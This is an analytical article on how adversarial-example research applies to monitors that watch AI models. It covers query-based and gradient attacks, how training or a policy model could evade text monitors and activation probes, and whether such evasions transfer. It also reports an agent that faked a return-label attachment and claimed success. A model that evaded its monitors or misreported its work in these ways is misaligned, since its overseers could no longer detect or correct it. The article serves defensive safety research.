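# Lessons from adversarial-example research for models that evade their own monitors

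## Adversarial examples, monitors and how the two problems correspond

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. Work on such inputs began with spam filters and other security software, spread to image recognition in 2013, and later extended to language models, robotics and game-playing programs. It now matters for AI safety because AI developers run classifiers, called monitors, over the behavior of their own models to catch misconduct. A monitor can fail as an image classifier does, because misconduct may take a form that the monitor scores as harmless. It is an open question how much of the work on attacks and defenses still holds when the evasion comes from the monitored model itself, or from the process that trains it.

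### One altered picture

The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added an invisibly faint pattern to an image, which changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, gave it. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) recounts that the altered panda was labelled "gibbon" with high confidence.

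The pattern looks like noise but comes from a calculation. A network's error on a picture depends on the pixel values, and the gradient of that error gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change makes the error grow. Goodfellow and colleagues kept only the sign of each entry in the gradient and moved every pixel one small step ε that way:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters, J the error and η the pattern to add. In the demonstration ε was 0.007, which matches the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

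Such a small change can matter because it is made to every input at once. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n inputs and the weights have average size m, the pattern shifts the sum by εmn. A 224-by-224 color image has about 150,000 inputs, so the sum shifts by about 1,050 times the average weight size, even though no input changes by more than 0.007. If the signs of the changes were random, their effects would mostly cancel out and the shift would be about 400 times smaller. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable for the same reason.

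The formal definition is short. Let f(x) be the label that a classifier gives to x, and suppose that this label is correct. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. The bars stand for a distance, which in the panda case is the largest change to any one pixel. The budget has to be small enough that no perturbation within it changes the true label, because if the image really became a gibbon, classifying it as one would be correct. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes the phenomenon in these terms.

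The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce it. They made the network AlexNet label a series of altered pictures "ostrich". They also showed that, on handwritten digits, calculated changes reduce accuracy far more than random noise does. A calculated distortion of about 0.06 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero, while the network still classified 51% of digits correctly under random noise of size 1, which left them barely readable.

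An older line of work studied real adversaries, such as spammers who disguise their messages, but at first it dealt only with linear and similarly simple classifiers. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked classifiers that detect malware in PDF files. Such a detector computes a score g(x), positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker starts from a malicious file x⁰ and looks for the version with the lowest score within a distance d_max of it, because a file that only just passes is easy to catch by shifting the threshold. Biggio and colleagues also added a term that drew the altered file toward the features of known legitimate files. The method works on nonlinear classifiers too, and the detectors were easy to evade. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits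 this work with first showing that gradient-based optimization could defeat learned classifiers, before the same weakness was discovered in deep networks.

Malware is a closer precedent for monitors than the altered panda image. The image has no function to preserve, but a malware author needs the altered file to get a low score from the detector and still do harm.

### What a monitor reads

The policy model is the AI model being monitored. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is whatever maps situations to actions. A monitor is a trained classifier that scores the policy model's behavior for signs of misconduct. When the score passes a threshold, the developers' system can block the action, raise an alert or call in a person.

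A text monitor reads the policy model's outputs, actions or written reasoning, and is usually a language model itself. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier AI agent to review another's actions and reasoning as typical practice. Including the reasoning is useful because it can reveal far more than actions and outputs alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025).

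In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated applications. In one task, the agent had to return a cabinet ordered from Amazon and forward the email with the return label to the user's friend. The label attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote a text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second run got the higher task-completion score. To catch such reports, Zhang and colleagues had a language model read the record of each run in time order and check every claim against what the agent had seen and done by then. They count a claim that the record contradicts as falsification, but do not count an honestly reported failure as deception.

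An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the policy model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it works. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the simplest form. With hⱼ for the activations at token j, w for a list of learned weights and b for a constant, the probe averages the products w·hⱼ over all n tokens, adds b, and squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1:

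score = σ((1/n) Σⱼ w·hⱼ + b)

The probe flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold τ. It needs very little extra computation because the policy model has already computed the activations. The formula is also a weighted sum, and the εmn argument holds exactly for classifiers of this kind, although nobody outside the model can change its activations one by one as an attacker can change pixels.

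Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, apply a more elaborate probe to Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. The probe's score rises from near zero as Beam reads a harmful request, and the probe raises an alert at the first token whose score crosses the threshold. In tests the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and a text monitor caught 72.7%, with both set to flag at most 5% of benign validation traces. This probe is designed to detect users who misuse the model and the help it gives them. There is less evidence on detecting misconduct that originates with the model. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, separated models' deceptive arguments from honest ones with over 90% accuracy at best, but did no better than chance on the smallest models they tried.

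Developers combine the two kinds. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system that starts with activation probes, then uses a model-based reviewer, then an investigative agent, and finally human response.

### The correspondence

| | Image classifier | Malware detector | Monitor of a policy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A network that names the object in a picture | A classifier that scores files as malicious or legitimate | A text monitor or an activation probe |
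| Attacker | A researcher | The malware's author | The training run, the developers' choices between models, or the policy model itself |
| Thing altered | Pixel values | The file's contents, mostly by addition | Outputs, actions and written reasoning, or the activations behind them |
| Limit on alteration | No pixel may change by more than ε | Distance d_max, and the file must still work | No fixed distance; the behavior must still achieve its end |
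| Feedback received | The full gradient | Anything from the full model to labels for chosen files | A score for each attempt in training, a verdict on each finished model, or nothing |
| Meaning of success | A wrong label on a picture that looks the same | A harmful file passes as legitimate | Misconduct continues and the score stays below the threshold |

In adversarial-example research, a white-box attacker knows the target's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker can only query the target and see its outputs. Biggio and colleagues also considered an attacker who lacks the detector but can train a stand-in, called a surrogate, on similar data. An attack built against the surrogate transfers if it also succeeds against the real target. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defense it faces.

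Adversarial training means training a classifier on attacks generated against it as it trains. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right under the strongest attack tried within the budget, so the figure can overstate robustness if that attack is weak. A certificate is a proof that the classifier's answer cannot change anywhere within a stated region, and it does not depend on any particular attack.

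The correspondence is weakest in the row on limits. Reinforcement learning offers a rough substitute for ε, because developers often penalize the policy model for its KL divergence from an earlier version of itself. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, in nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms). But the penalty applies to an average, which can be small even when the model's distribution changes a lot on rare inputs.

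### Three routes to evasion

People who write malware want it to get past the classifier, but a monitor can fail without a person trying to evade it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives the fullest early explanation of why. It distinguishes a main system, the model that will act in the world, from the helper systems that train or check it. The essay argues that helpers are exploitable by default, like every other machine-learning system that has faced a well-resourced attack, and that main systems will exploit them. Its best evidence comes from the board game Go, where programs are designed to withstand an opponent. FAR.AI researchers trained an adversary that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 97% of games, using less than 14% of the computing power that went into training KataGo.

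Pressure of this kind reaches a monitor most directly when developers put its score into the training reward, for instance as

reward = task reward − λ × monitor score,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The policy model can raise this total by giving up the misconduct, or by continuing it in a form that scores lower. Nothing in the formula favors the honest solution. *hacktrace* (2026) compares penalties of this sort for a model that writes code, where the misconduct is reward hacking, meaning that the model collects the reward through a shortcut and leaves the task undone. One penalty comes from the model's activations as it writes, the other from an extra pass in which it reports on itself.

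Selection by developers works more slowly and is easier to overlook. The monitor's score is not part of the reward, but when the monitor flags a model, the developers adjust the data or settings and train again. Suppose, for illustration, that one run in ten yields a well-behaved model, which always passes, and that the monitor catches nine in ten of the misbehaving ones. If the developers train once and abandon the project on a failure, they have a 9% chance of deploying a misbehaving model. If they retrain until a model passes, and each run is independent, the chance rises to 47%, even though the monitor is just as accurate.

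The FAR.AI researchers expect laboratories to behave in the second way, since few will scrap an expensive system over one failed check, and they compare the result to overfitting to a test set. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training among the company's regular measures, so the opportunity exists. A monitor escapes this pressure only if it is held out, meaning that its scores never influence the training or selection of the policy model.

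A deployed model may also evade its monitor deliberately. This is the only route that requires intent. The model would need some understanding that it is being monitored and a goal that detection would frustrate. It would also get little feedback. Researchers at FAR.AI consider this kind of exploit difficult because the model may know only part of the monitor's design and cannot practice against it, though they add that adversarial examples often transfer. In training and selection, the "adversary" may be just gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters. It can find a monitor's blind spots whether or not the resulting model has any goals concerning the monitor.

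The same authors rated the major alignment methods by how capable the main system would be of exploiting its helper and how much incentive it would have to do so. They call the result a "subjective risk matrix", and it is not based on measurements.

| Alignment method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, which stands in for a human judge | Medium | High | High |
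| Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work that is too hard to judge alone | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning from demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification, in which a model trained by imitation consults copies of itself and a new model learns from the result | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools, such as adversarial testing and transparency methods | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

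These ratings depend mostly on the main system's incentive to exploit the helper. Both high-risk methods train the main system on the helper's verdict. Amplification offers the greatest ability to exploit but rates only medium, because a model that consults copies of itself gains nothing by asking questions that make them fail. The matrix also implies that a monitor's risk depends on how developers use it. A monitor that only checks finished models belongs with the auditing tools in the last row, but it moves to the first row once developers add its score to the reward.

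Even so, the flat prediction that main systems *will* exploit their helpers seems too strong. It depends on helpers staying vulnerable, and the authors gave a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms the economy and society. A vulnerable helper may also go unexploited. For example, *hacktrace* cites a 2025 comparison in which a penalty based on a probe nearly eliminated reward hacking. For any such result, a fall in the penalized score is weak evidence by itself, since the score falls whether the model stops hacking or learns to evade the monitor. Telling these apart takes a held-out monitor or some direct check on what the model did.

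## How much access to the monitor evasion requires

Evading a classifier is a search that gets harder as the attacker learns less from each attempt. With the most access, the attacker can compute the gradient of the classifier's score. With less access, the attacker sees only the score for each input, or just a yes-or-no flag. With no feedback, the attacker has to guess what the classifier misses, or practice on a surrogate classifier and hope the attack transfers.

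Experiments on image classifiers suggest that restricting an attacker's access doesn't necessarily add much protection. Attackers who see only labels still succeed about nine times in ten, though they need far more queries. This matters for monitors because reinforcement learning supplies a very large number of queries.

### Following the gradient

The altered panda took a single step along the sign of the gradient. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. The standard version is projected gradient descent:

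x⁽ᵗ⁾ = Π(x⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ − η · sign(gₜ))

Here gₜ is the gradient of the quantity the attacker wants to reduce, η is the step size, and Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) ran between 100 and 10,000 steps of such attacks and remarked that the exact choice of optimizer matters far less than whether the attack is iterative.

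For the averaging probe described earlier, the gradient is simple enough to write out. With w for the probe's weights and n for the number of tokens, the slope of its score s with respect to the activations at any token is

s(1 − s) · w / n

so the direction that lowers the score fastest is the same at every token: against the weights w. A training procedure that differentiates through the probe has this direction available at every update, without any trial and error. That is white-box access.

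### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who sees only scores can still estimate a gradient by moving each pixel's three color values slightly up and slightly down, one at a time, and recording how the score changes. For a color image of 299 by 299 pixels, this takes 536,406 queries per gradient, and an attack needs many gradients.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used a cheaper method called natural evolution strategies. It changes all the pixels at once, at random, and averages the random patterns according to the scores they receive:

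∇F(x) ≈ (1/σn) Σᵢ δᵢ F(x + σδᵢ)

F is the score, δᵢ is a pattern of random Gaussian noise, σ sets the size of the noise and n is the number of queries. Patterns that raise the score get more weight in the average, so the average tends to point toward higher scores. Using the patterns in opposite pairs, δ and −δ, cancels the part of the score that does not depend on the noise. Strictly, the formula estimates the gradient of a slightly smoothed version of F.

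Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries for each estimate of a gradient with 268,203 entries. Each estimate is very crude, but it is right on average and the attack takes many steps. They tested the attack on InceptionV3, an image-recognition network, with ε = 0.05. For each picture, they picked a wrong label at random and counted the attack as a success only if the network gave that label.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
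|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The last two settings needed an extra idea, because the network's output for the original picture does not include the target label, so the attacker has no score to improve. Ilyas and colleagues therefore started from a picture in the target class and moved it toward the original in stages, keeping the target label in the output throughout. When even the probability was hidden, they estimated a score from labels. They submitted 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture and counted how many kept the target label. A picture keeps its label under noise more often when it is well inside the target class than when it is near the boundary, so this count works as a score. Each gradient estimate takes 50 copies for each of 50 noise patterns,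 or 2,500 queries.

Hiding the scores made the attack take about 230 times as many queries and cut its success rate by nine points. The difference in money is modest. Ilyas and colleagues report that a commercial detector of indecent images charges upwards of $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At $2.40, the median attack would cost about $22 with scores and about $6,500 with labels only. They also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns "confidence scores" of unclear meaning for a varying number of labels. The service labelled their altered photograph of skiers "dog", with a score of 91%.

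These figures probably overstate the number of queries an attacker would need today. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) already listed several methods that skip gradient estimation and use significantly fewer queries. Attackers who start from an example built against a surrogate model can need even fewer.

A monitor also differs from an image classifier in ways that help the attacker. It has only two answers, so the attacker only needs to get below one threshold, which is easier than producing one chosen label among a thousand. A monitor also usually outputs a single number, so an attacker who sees that number sees the monitor's full output, and the middle row of the table has no equivalent. Text makes the attack harder in one respect, because a sentence can't be changed by a tiny random amount the way pixels can. The attack needs a substitute for those changes, and a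 language model already has one because it samples its responses at random.

### Reinforcement learning makes the same estimate

Ilyas and colleagues took their formula from reinforcement learning. Salimans, Ho and colleagues had used it in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) to train programs that play Atari games and control simulated robots. They added noise to a network's parameters, whereas Ilyas and colleagues added it to pixels. Salimans and colleagues point out that their method uses the same mathematical technique as REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind the policy-gradient methods used to train language models.

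The device takes three lines to derive. Let πθ(y) be the probability that a policy model with parameters θ writes the response y, and let m(y) be the monitor's score for that response. The average score is the sum of πθ(y)m(y) over all possible responses. Only πθ depends on the parameters, and the gradient of any probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Therefore

∇θ E[m(y)] = Σ m(y) ∇θ πθ(y)
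= Σ πθ(y) m(y) ∇θ log πθ(y)
= E[m(y) ∇θ log πθ(y)]

The last line is an average over responses that the policy model writes, so a training run can estimate it by sampling. The run generates responses, gets a score for each, and changes the parameters to make high-scoring responses less likely and low-scoring ones more likely. It moves against this gradient because the monitor's score is a penalty. The attack on images is the special case where π is Gaussian noise around a picture x. Then ∇ₓ log π equals δ/σ, and the expression becomes the formula for natural evolution strategies.

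The result contains no gradient of m. The survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the estimator uses only the final value of the function, so it works with discrete functions and black-box simulators. Researchers first derived it in the 1960s, in one case for the design of nuclear reactors. Only the probability distribution that produces the samples has to be differentiable, and a language model meets that condition.

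A text monitor can therefore influence the policy model's training without being differentiable. The monitor might be another company's language model, accessed over the internet, that writes a paragraph of reasoning and then gives a score from 0 to 10. Nobody could compute a gradient through that process, but if the score enters the reward, training still follows an estimate of the gradient.

Training can use an activation probe in this way too. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small classifier on top of a frozen language model estimates the probability that a response meets a given criterion, which serves as the reward. The classifier is differentiable, but training here uses only the number it outputs.

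The estimator's drawback is noise. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with methods that differentiate the reward directly, which typically have lower variance because they use the reward's slope as well as its value. Salimans and colleagues show that the variance of a policy gradient grows almost in proportion to the number of actions. If an agent writes 10,000 tokens and gets one score at the end, the score does not indicate which tokens were responsible.

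Training makes up for the noise with a large number of queries. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports batches of 512 prompts with 16 responses each. If a monitor scored every response, one batch would use 8,192 queries. Two batches would exceed the median for the score-based attack on InceptionV3, and about 330 would reach the median for the label-only attack. This comparison is rough, and in one respect it exaggerates the pressure from training, because Ilyas and colleagues used all of those queries on a single picture, while a training run spreads them over many prompts. But the attack has to start again for each picture, whereas what a policy model learns about a monitor can carry over to its later responses.

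### When yes-or-no flags give no direction

A flag carries less information than a score, and sometimes it carries none that training can use. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, shows why. For each prompt it samples a group of responses and converts each reward r into an "advantage":

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a policy model misbehaves on some task, the monitor returns only a flag, and 1% of the model's responses go unflagged. A group of eight responses contains at least one unflagged response with probability 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%. In the other 92.3% of groups, every response gets the same penalty. Subtracting the group mean removes that penalty, so the flags in these groups don't affect training. Differences in task reward still push the model to do the task better.

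Bay and Yearick (2026) call such groups "silent" in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. If p is the share of responses with one of two possible rewards and G is the group size, a group is silent with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. A numerical score avoids the problem almost entirely. Eight responses may all be well above the threshold, but if one scores 0.97 and the rest 0.99, training can still favor the higher-scoring responses. If nothing else in the reward varies, dividing by the standard deviation makes this tiny gap count as much as a large one.

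The 7.7% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a batch of 512 prompts would still contain about 40 groups with an unflagged response. Bay and Yearick also prove that the size of the update from a group of G responses with k successes is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G. This is 0.33 for one unflagged response among eight, about two-thirds of the maximum of 0.5 for an even split. As unflagged responses become more common, more groups produce an update. Once 10% of responses go unflagged, 57% of groups contain at least one. The method in *DAPO*, designed to make training on math problems more efficient, speeds this up further by discarding groups that produce no update and sampling new ones until the batch is full.

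Silent groups are also normal in successful training. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of silent groups at 44% when each group has eight samples.

Flags offer substantial protection only when unflagged responses are much rarer than 1%. If one response in a million goes unflagged, training with batches of 8,192 responses would produce one about every 120 batches. The protection therefore depends heavily on how often the policy model gets past the monitor by chance before training begins. Some unflagged responses will be honest, and training on flags rewards them as much as evasive ones. Whether training reinforces honesty or evasion more depends partly on which the model produces more often at the start, and measured outcomes vary.

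### Obfuscated gradients

A developer might try to protect a monitor by making its gradient useless, for example by rounding its output or adding randomness. Designers of image classifiers tried many versions of this, and most failed. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their designers had argued, without proof, that the defenses would withstand an attacker with full access. Seven of the nine relied on making gradients useless, which Athalye and colleagues call obfuscating them. The researchers' attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partially, under the conditions that each defense's designers had set.

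Athalye and colleagues distinguish three types of obfuscated gradient. A *shattered* gradient is missing or wrong, usually because the defense includes a non-differentiable step. One such defense, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Because the row changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the encoding as designed but substituted a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient. The defense's designers had combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack reduced this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

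A *stochastic* gradient comes from a defense that makes random choices, so a gradient computed for one choice misleads the attacker about the others. One defense randomly resized and padded each picture. Its designers measured 32.8% accuracy under their own strongest attack and considered an attack over many more random choices computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over the random choices, and accuracy fell to zero.

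*Vanishing or exploding* gradients arise when a defense runs a network many times in a row, which multiplies many slopes together. One example is PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean up each picture before classification. Its claimed accuracy under attack was 46%, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 9%.

An uninformative gradient does not make a monitor robust, because the misclassified inputs still exist and an attacker can find them another way. For example, when the score s of the probe described above is 0.9999, the factor s(1 − s) in the slope of the score is about 2,500 times smaller than when s is 0.5, so an attack that follows this slope may stall. But the weighted sum that the probe converts into its score has the same slope everywhere, so an attacker can follow the sum instead and find the same misclassified inputs.

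If a black-box attack, which can only submit queries, does better than an attack with full access, that is a warning sign. The attacker with full access knows strictly more, so the model probably makes errors that the gradient doesn't reveal. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of this kind and caution that they may not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found that the signs miss a defense that adds learned amounts of noise inside the network. In one test, the defense appeared to raise accuracy under attack from 50.9% to 60.6%. When they averaged the gradient over 25 samples of the noise, accuracy was 44.5%, lower than with no defense.

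Text monitors have obfuscated gradients even when nobody intends it. The policy model outputs discrete tokens, which break the gradient, and a language model acting as monitor may also sample its reasoning at random. Neither fact offers much protection from reinforcement learning, because the policy-gradient estimate does not use the monitor's gradient and averages over the randomness of both models. The monitor's randomness makes training noisier and slower but does not change the average direction of the updates.

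### What reaches the policy model

The signal from a monitor depends on where developers use it.

| Situation | Signal | Closest kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training with a text monitor in the reward | One score or flag per response, thousands per batch | Black-box queries |
| Training with a differentiable probe in the loss | The slope of the score for every activation, at every update | White-box gradient descent |
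| Selection by developers | One verdict per finished model | Random search over a few candidates |
| Deployment | Usually nothing, sometimes a visible block | Guesswork or a surrogate |

The second row of the table applies only if training differentiates through the probe. The essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* distinguishes this from adding the probe's score to the reward, which gives the policy model no gradient through the probe. Adding the score to the reward belongs in the first row, except that the policy model can lower the score by changing its activations as well as its text. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, rules out changes to the activations by running its reward probes on a frozen copy of the model, which reads the text that the trained model writes. This in effect turns the probe into a text monitor.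 Goodfire presents it as a way to keep the model from learning to evade the probes. It removes the most direct way to evade them, but text that the frozen copy misreads would still earn a better score.

Selection looks like a very slow form of evolution strategies, which also need only one number per variant of a model. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used the method to fine-tune every parameter of language models with billions of parameters. Developers compare far fewer variants. A choice among ten models conveys at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. That is enough to pick out an evasive model if one is already among the ten, but far too little to build one by small improvements. Much more information flows from the monitor into the next model if developers also read the flagged transcripts and change the training data in response.

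In deployment, the policy model normally doesn't see the monitor's score. If the system blocks an action, the model may be able to infer that something flagged it, which is equivalent to one label-only query. A handful of these is far fewer than 2.7 million, but a capable model could use each one better than an attack based on random noise does. It may also know something about monitors from its training data, so the query counts for images are a poor guide here.

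### Which signals a developer can withhold

Athalye and colleagues argue that any convincing test of a defense should assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can submit queries. This assumption is sensible for a defense against outsiders. But developers who train a policy model choose what the "attacker" receives, so they can withhold a signal from it.

The gradient is the easiest signal to withhold. Developers can keep the probe out of the loss, and if they want its score in the reward, they can run it on a frozen copy of the model. They can also replace scores with yes-or-no flags. Judging by the image results, this would slow evasion by a factor of a few hundred, which a large training run may be able to overcome. It would help much more if unflagged misconduct is very rare initially. But flags also weaken the training signal for honest improvement.

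If developers also keep the flags out of training, they remove all direct pressure on the monitor, though a second monitor that stays in the reward may have similar blind spots. The verdict on a finished model is harder to withhold, because developers run the monitor to act on what it finds, but they can limit the number of attempts. In the earlier retraining example, a limit of two runs would lower the chance of deploying a misbehaving model from 47% to 16%. In deployment, developers can record a flag silently when the action is harmless enough to allow, but the policy model may notice when they block an action.

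## Whether evasion of one monitor works on another

Keeping a monitor out of training protects it only if evasion learned against other monitors does not also work on it. Research on image classifiers gives little reason to expect this, since an attack built on one network often fools others. A second monitor still helps, but usually much less than its accuracy suggests. It probably helps most when it reads something the policy model did not write.

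### Why attacks transfer

The 2013 paper that introduced the term "adversarial examples" found that images altered to fool one network can also fool others. The usual explanation is that networks trained on similar data for similar purposes learn similar mappings from inputs to outputs, including similar mistakes.

The linear classifier from the panda example shows how little similarity this takes. The pattern shifts that classifier's sum by εmn because each small change follows the sign of a weight. Now show the same altered picture to a second linear classifier whose weights all have size m. A change pushes its sum the same way only where the two classifiers' weights agree in sign. If a share a of the signs agree, the shift is

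εmn(2a − 1)

When a is 55%, barely above chance, the second classifier's sum still moves by a tenth of the full amount, or about 105 times the weight size. Random changes would move it far less.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) offers a newer account based on how networks store concepts. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap, and a change aimed at one concept also affects others. Models trained on similar data develop similar overlaps, which would explain why the same attack works on several of them. The clearest evidence comes from synthetic settings where the researchers could control the amount of overlap.

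### Changes to inputs and changes to activations

Some attacks do not transfer. Two earlier studies found images that made one vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) comply with harmful requests, but the images seemed to fail on other such models. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that transfer depends on where an attack acts. Attacks on a model's input can transfer, but attacks on its internal representation generally do not unless the two models' representations line up.

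Their mathematical case starts with a network that turns an input x into a list of H activations, φ(x), and then takes a weighted sum:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network computes exactly the same function with different internals. An invertible matrix Q relates the two:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw

Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, including altered ones. Any attack on x therefore harms both equally. But if the attacker instead adds a vector δ to the activations, the first network's output changes by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ), and these generally differ.

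For a given length of δ, the most damaging choice points along w. The transfer ratio R is the harm this δ does to the second network divided by the harm it does to the first:

R = w·(Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. If Q is a random rotation, R is as likely to be negative as positive, so half the time the attack pushes the second network the wrong way. The expected size of R is approximately

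E|R| ≈ √(2/(πH))

With H = 4,096, a common width for language models, this is √(2/12,868), or about 0.012, so the harm to the second network is about one-eightieth of the harm to the first. The average falls slowly as networks get wider, since halving it takes four times as many dimensions. The chance of strong transfer falls much faster. At this width, Gupta and colleagues' bound puts the chance that R exceeds 0.1 in either direction below three in a billion.

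To test the idea on real networks, they then trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, and built perturbations that made pictures of one class look like another. Pixel perturbations worked on other networks about as well as on the attacked networks, or slightly less well. Activation perturbations fooled the attacked networks but mostly failed on the others, with some transfer at the earliest layer. Neither a larger perturbation budget nor attacking up to seven networks at once seemed to improve transfer.

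For language models, the representation attack was a "soft prompt", 80 learned vectors that enter the model directly and need not correspond to any words. Soft prompts built on one model almost always failed on independently developed models of the same width. They were also unstable on the original model, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their conclusions. Text attacks sometimes transferred. Gupta and colleagues built strings of text against two vision-language models at a time and tried them on 14 others. Success ranged from 0 to 100% and tended to be higher when the models shared an underlying language model. On their account, image attacks fail to transfer because an adapter converts images into activations in a format specific to each model.

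The exception, transfer between versions of the same model, matters to developers who release one model in many versions. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on three datasets and kept 13 versions. The cosine similarity between two versions' activations averaged above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models. Soft prompts transferred consistently between the versions, often with no loss of strength.

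### Applying the rotation argument to monitors

The first half of the argument applies to text monitors because they all read the same kind of input. When a policy model changes its wording or actions, it changes an input that every text monitor receives. Two text monitors do not compute identical functions, so an evasion that works on one will not always work on the other, but developers should expect both to miss some of the same evasions.

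The 0.012 figure does not apply to two probes on the same policy model, because both read the same activations and no rotation separates them. Suppose the first probe has weights w and the second v. The change that lowers the first probe's weighted sum fastest points against w. It lowers the second probe's sum by cos(v, w) times as much as an equally large change aimed at the second probe would. Two probes fitted to the same examples at the same layer probably point in similar directions, which makes that fraction large.

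A developer could look for a second probe nearly perpendicular to the first. Such a probe may exist if the policy model encodes signs of misconduct in several places, but it is doubtful that it would offer protection, because training adjusts the whole network and can alter all of those places together. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which evasion of activation monitors generalized to unseen probes.

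The rotation argument also applies little to a probe on a different model, because such a probe is in effect a text monitor, like the probes on a frozen copy described earlier.

The argument is more useful when developers replace the policy model. If they train a new one from scratch and fit a new probe to it, there is no particular reason to expect a distortion of the old model's activations to reappear, although the new model may develop its own. If they fine-tune the old model, its internal geometry probably stays much the same, so they should assume that any evasion carries over.

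### Defended models share weaknesses

Defenses make image classifiers harder to fool, but they can also make them alike. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine transfer attacks on 181 image classifiers. Some were ordinary ("undefended") models, and others had training or other measures meant to withstand attacks ("defended"). Attackers did better on average when their surrogate had the same status as the target. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the attacks raised the targets' error rates by these amounts, in percentage points:

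| Surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.4 | 2.5 |
| Defended, of median robustness | 20.9 | 9.0 |

In the most striking case, an attack added 3.4 points of error to defended models when it was built on an undefended surrogate, and 17.2 points when it was built on a defended one. Earlier benchmarks had used only undefended surrogates, so they made defended models look safer than they were. Among defended surrogates, the degree of robustness made little difference.

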